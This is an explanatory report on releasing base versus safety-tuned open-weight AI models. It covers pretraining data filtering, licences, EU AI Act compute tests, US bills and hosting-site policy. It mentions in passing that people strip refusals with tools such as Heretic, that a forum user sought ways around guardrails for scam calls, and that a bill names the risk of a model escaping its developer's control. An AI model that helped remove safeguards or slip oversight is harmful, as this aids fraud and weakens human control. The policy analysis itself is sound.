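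Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of prose, code, maths and general knowledge at their chosen filtering threshold. Stricter filtering mainly risked weakening the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test whether later fine-tuning would teach the model what had been filtered out.

Their results also show how hard it is to choose a filter. They tried six kinds of classifier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on test documents. But when they added it as a second check on a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filtering. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents, which Claude had written. A developer might discover such a mistake only after paying for a whole pretraining run.

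However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and suggests that success may depend on the details of the method.

### Knowledge a model can work out

A strong model might reconstruct what the filter removed. One reader of O'Brien's work gave the example of a model trained without bomb-making instructions. It would still learn physics and chemistry, and a user could describe a bomb without naming it. The reader argued that preventing such reconstruction would mean training the model on less science or making it worse at solving problems.

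Thinking Machines offers a partial answer for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model can't easily deduce, though the company concedes that a model with strong reasoning might still manage it. *Deep Ignorance* cannot settle whether it would, because its models were weak and had no training in extended reasoning. Even the unfiltered one scored 43% on questions where the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 65%. Repeating the experiment with a strong reasoning model would be far more informative.

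Knowledge of hacking is harder to separate from useful knowledge. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, so the same documents teach both skills. In 2025, O'Brien agreed that removing hacking skills without harming ordinary programming skills might be difficult, but said he had once thought the same about biology.

Moonshot AI has since tried to leave hacking knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters. It announced the model on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and from its reinforcement learning tasks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that some of this text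 came from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining.

The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still beat its predecessor. Moonshot changed the pretraining text and the later tasks together, so its figures don't show how much the filtering contributed, and no outsider has verified them. Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, and a 9.5-point drop might achieve that. But the model keeps most of the skill, and O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak".

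Filtering pretraining text is likely to be less effective against hacking than against biological weapons, because hacking depends more on skills that developers deliberately train in post-training.

### Checking a developer's claim

Several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have mentioned filtering their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Outsiders usually can't inspect the data, and they have no unfiltered version of the model to compare it with.

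Full disclosure has its own risk, because a published collection of deleted documents would give attackers a convenient training set. *Deep Ignorance* kept its deleted documents private but published its filtering code and both kinds of model.

Outsiders can still test the weights. When the researchers used circuit breaking alone to suppress the target knowledge, training on Wikipedia text soon brought it back, but the same training did not restore it in the filtered models. A tester could use this difference to tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Access to the base model would make the results easier to interpret, since a low score on an aligned version might only reflect its safety tuning. But even if a model passes, a better attack could still recover the knowledge.

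### What success would change

If filtering kept dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, even when people retrained it or put papers in its prompt, publishing the base model would add little biological risk. That would answer one of the most serious objections to releasing both versions. Supporters of aligned-only release would still be concerned about the fourteen-year-old using the homework helper.

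If a release is judged by what the model can do without safeguards, filtering the pretraining data would be a new way to make some models safe enough to publish. The developer would have to plan the filtering before pretraining, because it does nothing for a finished model. The developer could also publish a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one on its own servers, but would then have to pay for two pretraining runs.

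Filtering does much less to prevent harassment and fraud. Ordinary text is enough to teach a model to write a threatening message to an ex-partner or a fake letter from a bank, since neither requires rare scientific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusiveness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

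They tested this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models built by other researchers, one of them pretrained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to make harmful by fine-tuning, and much easier to make harmful by putting a few harmful examples in the prompt. The researchers who built the models had suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to resist it well. Larger models may behave differently.

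Some knowledge is also dangerous or essential depending on who asks. The clinic's assistant needs information about dangerous doses of a medicine to warn a worried parent.

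## Who bears the risk, in practice and in law

A developer that releases a model decides how much safety work to leave to others, but it seldom suffers most if they do that work badly. If a clinic builds its assistant on a base model and forgets to prepare it for patients in crisis, a patient gets a bad answer and the clinic has to handle the complaint, which the developer may never hear about.

Victims of deliberate misuse are even further removed from the decision, because they never chose a model or agreed to a licence. WXXI News reports, for example, that a cybercrime forum user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic, a program that removes refusals.

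### Who can prevent harm and who suffers it

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, lists 15 ways to reduce the risks of open models and who could carry out each one. The table below takes a similar approach to the choice between versions. Its entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Party | Base and aligned both public | Only the aligned version public | Neither public (hosted access) |
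|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Can filter data and test before release, but can't recall the weights. Suffers mainly in reputation. Answers for the release, seldom for what others change. | Can also set default refusals for everyone who keeps them. Suffers and answers in the same way. | Can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Loses customers if it fails. Is the easiest party to hold responsible. |
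| Downstream developer | Has to add refusals, tests and filters if it starts from the base. Loses customers if they fail. Answers for its product. | Has to check that fine-tuning has not weakened the refusals. Suffers and answers in the same way. | Can add filters but relies on the original developer for the rest. Suffers and answers in the same way. |
| Hosting site | Can hide or delete a model, but not the copies people have downloaded. Suffers little. Answers mainly to takedown demands. | The same, with modified copies as the main problem. | Has no weights to host. |
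| User | Can do little about a careless product and suffers from its bad answers. Answers for deliberate misuse if someone identifies them. | Gets some protection from default refusals. Answers in the same way. | Gets further protection from monitoring. Is easier to trace after misuse. |
| Third party | Can prevent almost nothing and suffers the effects of misuse. Has nothing to answer for. | Much the same once modified copies circulate. | Is safer from known attackers, because the developer can cut them off. |

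Publishing the base model moves safety work to the developers who build on it. OpenAI did this work once for all gpt-oss users when it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. If ten companies each built on a base model, each would have to do the work itself, probably with fewer specialists, and its mistakes would reach its own users. But only developers who choose the base model take on this work, and they seem to be a minority.

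The choice matters less to third parties, because a scammer can use a modified copy of the aligned version instead.

Keeping both versions on the developer's servers makes more difference. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

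Partnership on AI recommends treating recklessness and deliberate misuse separately. Product-safety rules suit careless builders, while misuse may call for public measures such as better security at biological laboratories. The choice between base and aligned versions is closer to a product-safety problem because it mostly affects careless builders and their users.

### What the licences allow

A licence is a developer's main legal control over people who download its weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence, and Kimi K3 has its own licence. None of these licences distinguishes base models from aligned ones or forbids removing safety tuning.

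Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss, is a standard software licence much older than today's language models. Someone who strips gpt-oss of its refusals and republishes it has to include the licence and mark the changed files, but doesn't have to warn anyone about what the change does. Arcee AI released its two Trinity base models under the same licence, so the same terms apply to a model with no safety tuning and one trained to refuse.

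Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds one condition to the standard text, requiring very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2". Under the stricter licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. The licence also requires users to obey the law but expressly lets them fine-tune or otherwise modify the model. Its main restrictions protect Moonshot's business and do little for public safety.

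All three licences disclaim liability for harm. The disclaimer may limit what the clinic can claim, because the clinic accepted the licence when it used the model. It is much less likely to bind a stranger who lost money to a scammer. But she would still have to find a court with authority over the developer and show that the developer's conduct caused her loss. Showing this would be hard if others had modified and misused the model.

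Some developers do restrict use, such as the Chinese company MiniMax, which requires users of its models to follow a policy on prohibited uses. A developer could use a licence like this to ban the removal of refusals, but the ban would be difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Partnership on AI adds that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, that enforcement costs money, and that strict terms may drive users to less restricted models.

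A ban might still work against an identifiable company with assets. If the uploader is anonymous, the developer's most practical step would be to ask the hosting site to remove the copy.

### When a base model falls under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which usually means whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act defines such a model by its generality and its ability to perform many tasks competently, and does not distinguish base models from aligned ones.

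The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The *Deep Ignorance* models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, come to about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and fall below the threshold. A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ and is well above it.

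The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pretraining run and to include everything the same provider does to it afterwards. A developer that publishes both the base and aligned versions therefore has one model and one set of duties. A base model published alone also counts as a model if its pretraining was large enough.

The guidelines allow exceptions for models that can't do a wide range of tasks competently. A developer would find it hard to argue that a base model qualifies for one because it follows instructions badly, given the scores that Moonshot and DeepSeek publish for their own base models.

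### What the open-source exemption covers

The EU AI Act normally requires providers to document a model for regulators and for companies that build on it, and providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these duties, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing the weights reveals little about either.

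To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. The Commission rejects licences limited to non-commercial use, such as the one for Cohere's Tiny Aya. It also rejects licences that require separate commercial licences for specific uses, which probably rules out Kimi K3. Willison notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

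These conditions could discourage a developer from prohibiting users from removing refusals. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but it also expects that anyone can modify the model without restrictions. A ban on removing safety tuning restricts modification, so a developer that imposes one might lose the exemption. This is uncertain because the guidelines give no example of such a ban.

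The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cross that threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The exemption exists partly because an open release already makes a model fairly transparent, but transparency doesn't make a very capable model less dangerous. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

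A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, but the European Commission won't accept safeguards such as refusals as a reason. On this point, EU law is close to the view that developers should judge a release by what the model can do without safeguards.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, the threshold is

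$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{24}}{3} = 9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

| Change to the model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Provider under the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the weights to remove refusals | Close to zero | About 0% | No |
| The clinic trains on 2 million tokens, three times over | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.00004% | No |
| A company adds a language with 200 billion tokens | $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.3% | No |
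| A company continues pretraining on 6 trillion tokens | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 40% | Yes |

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead, which is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, for any other model. The company that added a language would then become a provider, although it did the same training. It would have duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the new data.

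The one-third compute test works for companies that turn a model into something substantially new, but it misses people who remove refusals, because doing so takes hardly any compute. The Commission could still decide that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, since the test is only indicative. But a hobbyist who gives away a modified copy may fall outside the Act, which covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

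The clinic might also have duties as the provider of a high-risk AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that someone whose changes produce such a system may become its provider. This would depend on what the assistant does for patients, not on which version of the model the clinic started from. The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability, so an injured patient would have to rely on other laws.

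### Federal proposals in the United States

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. It recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act, but not imposing restrictions at that time. The study followed an executive order by President Biden. The order's definition of a powerful model applied even if the developer had added safeguards, so it did not distinguish between base and aligned models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

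In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI argued that developers should test open models for the ways an attacker could feasibly modify them, including by fine-tuning. But it didn't think developers of cheaper models should have to assess catastrophic risks, because the cost could discourage small companies.

The federal proposals of 2026 also focus on the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would require companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors every six months. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists a report on "model weight, data center, and open source security" in its contents.

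Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, after its chief executive called for testing all sufficiently capable models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research is above $1 billion. These thresholds would exclude most people who publish modified copies of models. The published accounts of both drafts describe no separate rule for base models.

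A government power to block releases would matter especially for open weights, because the government can't recall them afterwards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate plan that would create this power for the most advanced models and let companies challenge the government's decisions in court. The senators had not published any text. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled.

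Anthropic's draft would allow blocking in fewer cases. The Commerce Department would have to go through a federal judge, and could ask to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. If a base model met this test, its aligned version might too, since people can remove its refusals. But the developer could argue that the refusals made the harm less likely, and a judge would have to decide how much weight to give that argument.

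Another bill could discourage large companies from publishing either version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that fines for ignoring a shutdown order could reach $20 million a day. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers but not a copy on someone else's computer, so it could not comply for open-weight models unless the final law made an exception.

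The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes encouraging releases instead. Under the proposal, AI companies could cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Publishing only aligned versions would apparently meet the publication requirement, so researchers who want base models might gain little.

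None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The September accord between President Trump and leading AI companies is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

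### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

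The law applies to models that a developer makes available for others to copy or modify, including those with open weights, but has no separate rule for base models. Its compute total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. It is unclear whether someone who slightly modifies a very large model would have to count all the compute the original developer used.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law and also has no separate rule for base models. More state laws may follow, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster than Congress. But the House draft would impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, and Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules.

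### What hosting sites do about modified copies

After someone publishes a modified copy of a model, often only the hosting site can quickly make it harder to find. Hugging Face openly lists thousands of such copies, so it evidently doesn't enforce a general ban on them. The International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, notes that sites like Hugging Face can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes", according to WXXI News. That description fits a model trained to write scam messages better than it fits a general assistant that never refuses, which a security researcher might also want.

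Partnership on AI suggests that hosting sites review complaints, suspend accounts, remove models that break their rules, and make others harder to find. These measures work better against uploaders, who need accounts, than against people who download models. A site that also runs models on its own servers can monitor how people use them there, much as the developer of a closed model can.

Sites could inspect models before publishing them, but this would slow down developers who upload frequent revisions. It might also make a site look more like a publisher than a neutral host, with more responsibility for what it carries. Under the EU guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site.

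Base models complicate any rule about missing safeguards. A site that banned only models stripped of their safety tuning would still allow a base model that answers some of the same requests. Banning every model without safety tuning would also block the base models that researchers and downstream developers use.

Even a site with strict rules could do little about copies hosted elsewhere. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told NPR that he is working to keep the program available if sites like Hugging Face start removing modified models. He objects to a few companies deciding what AI may say, and he thinks giving unrestricted models only to the powerful would make their power permanent.
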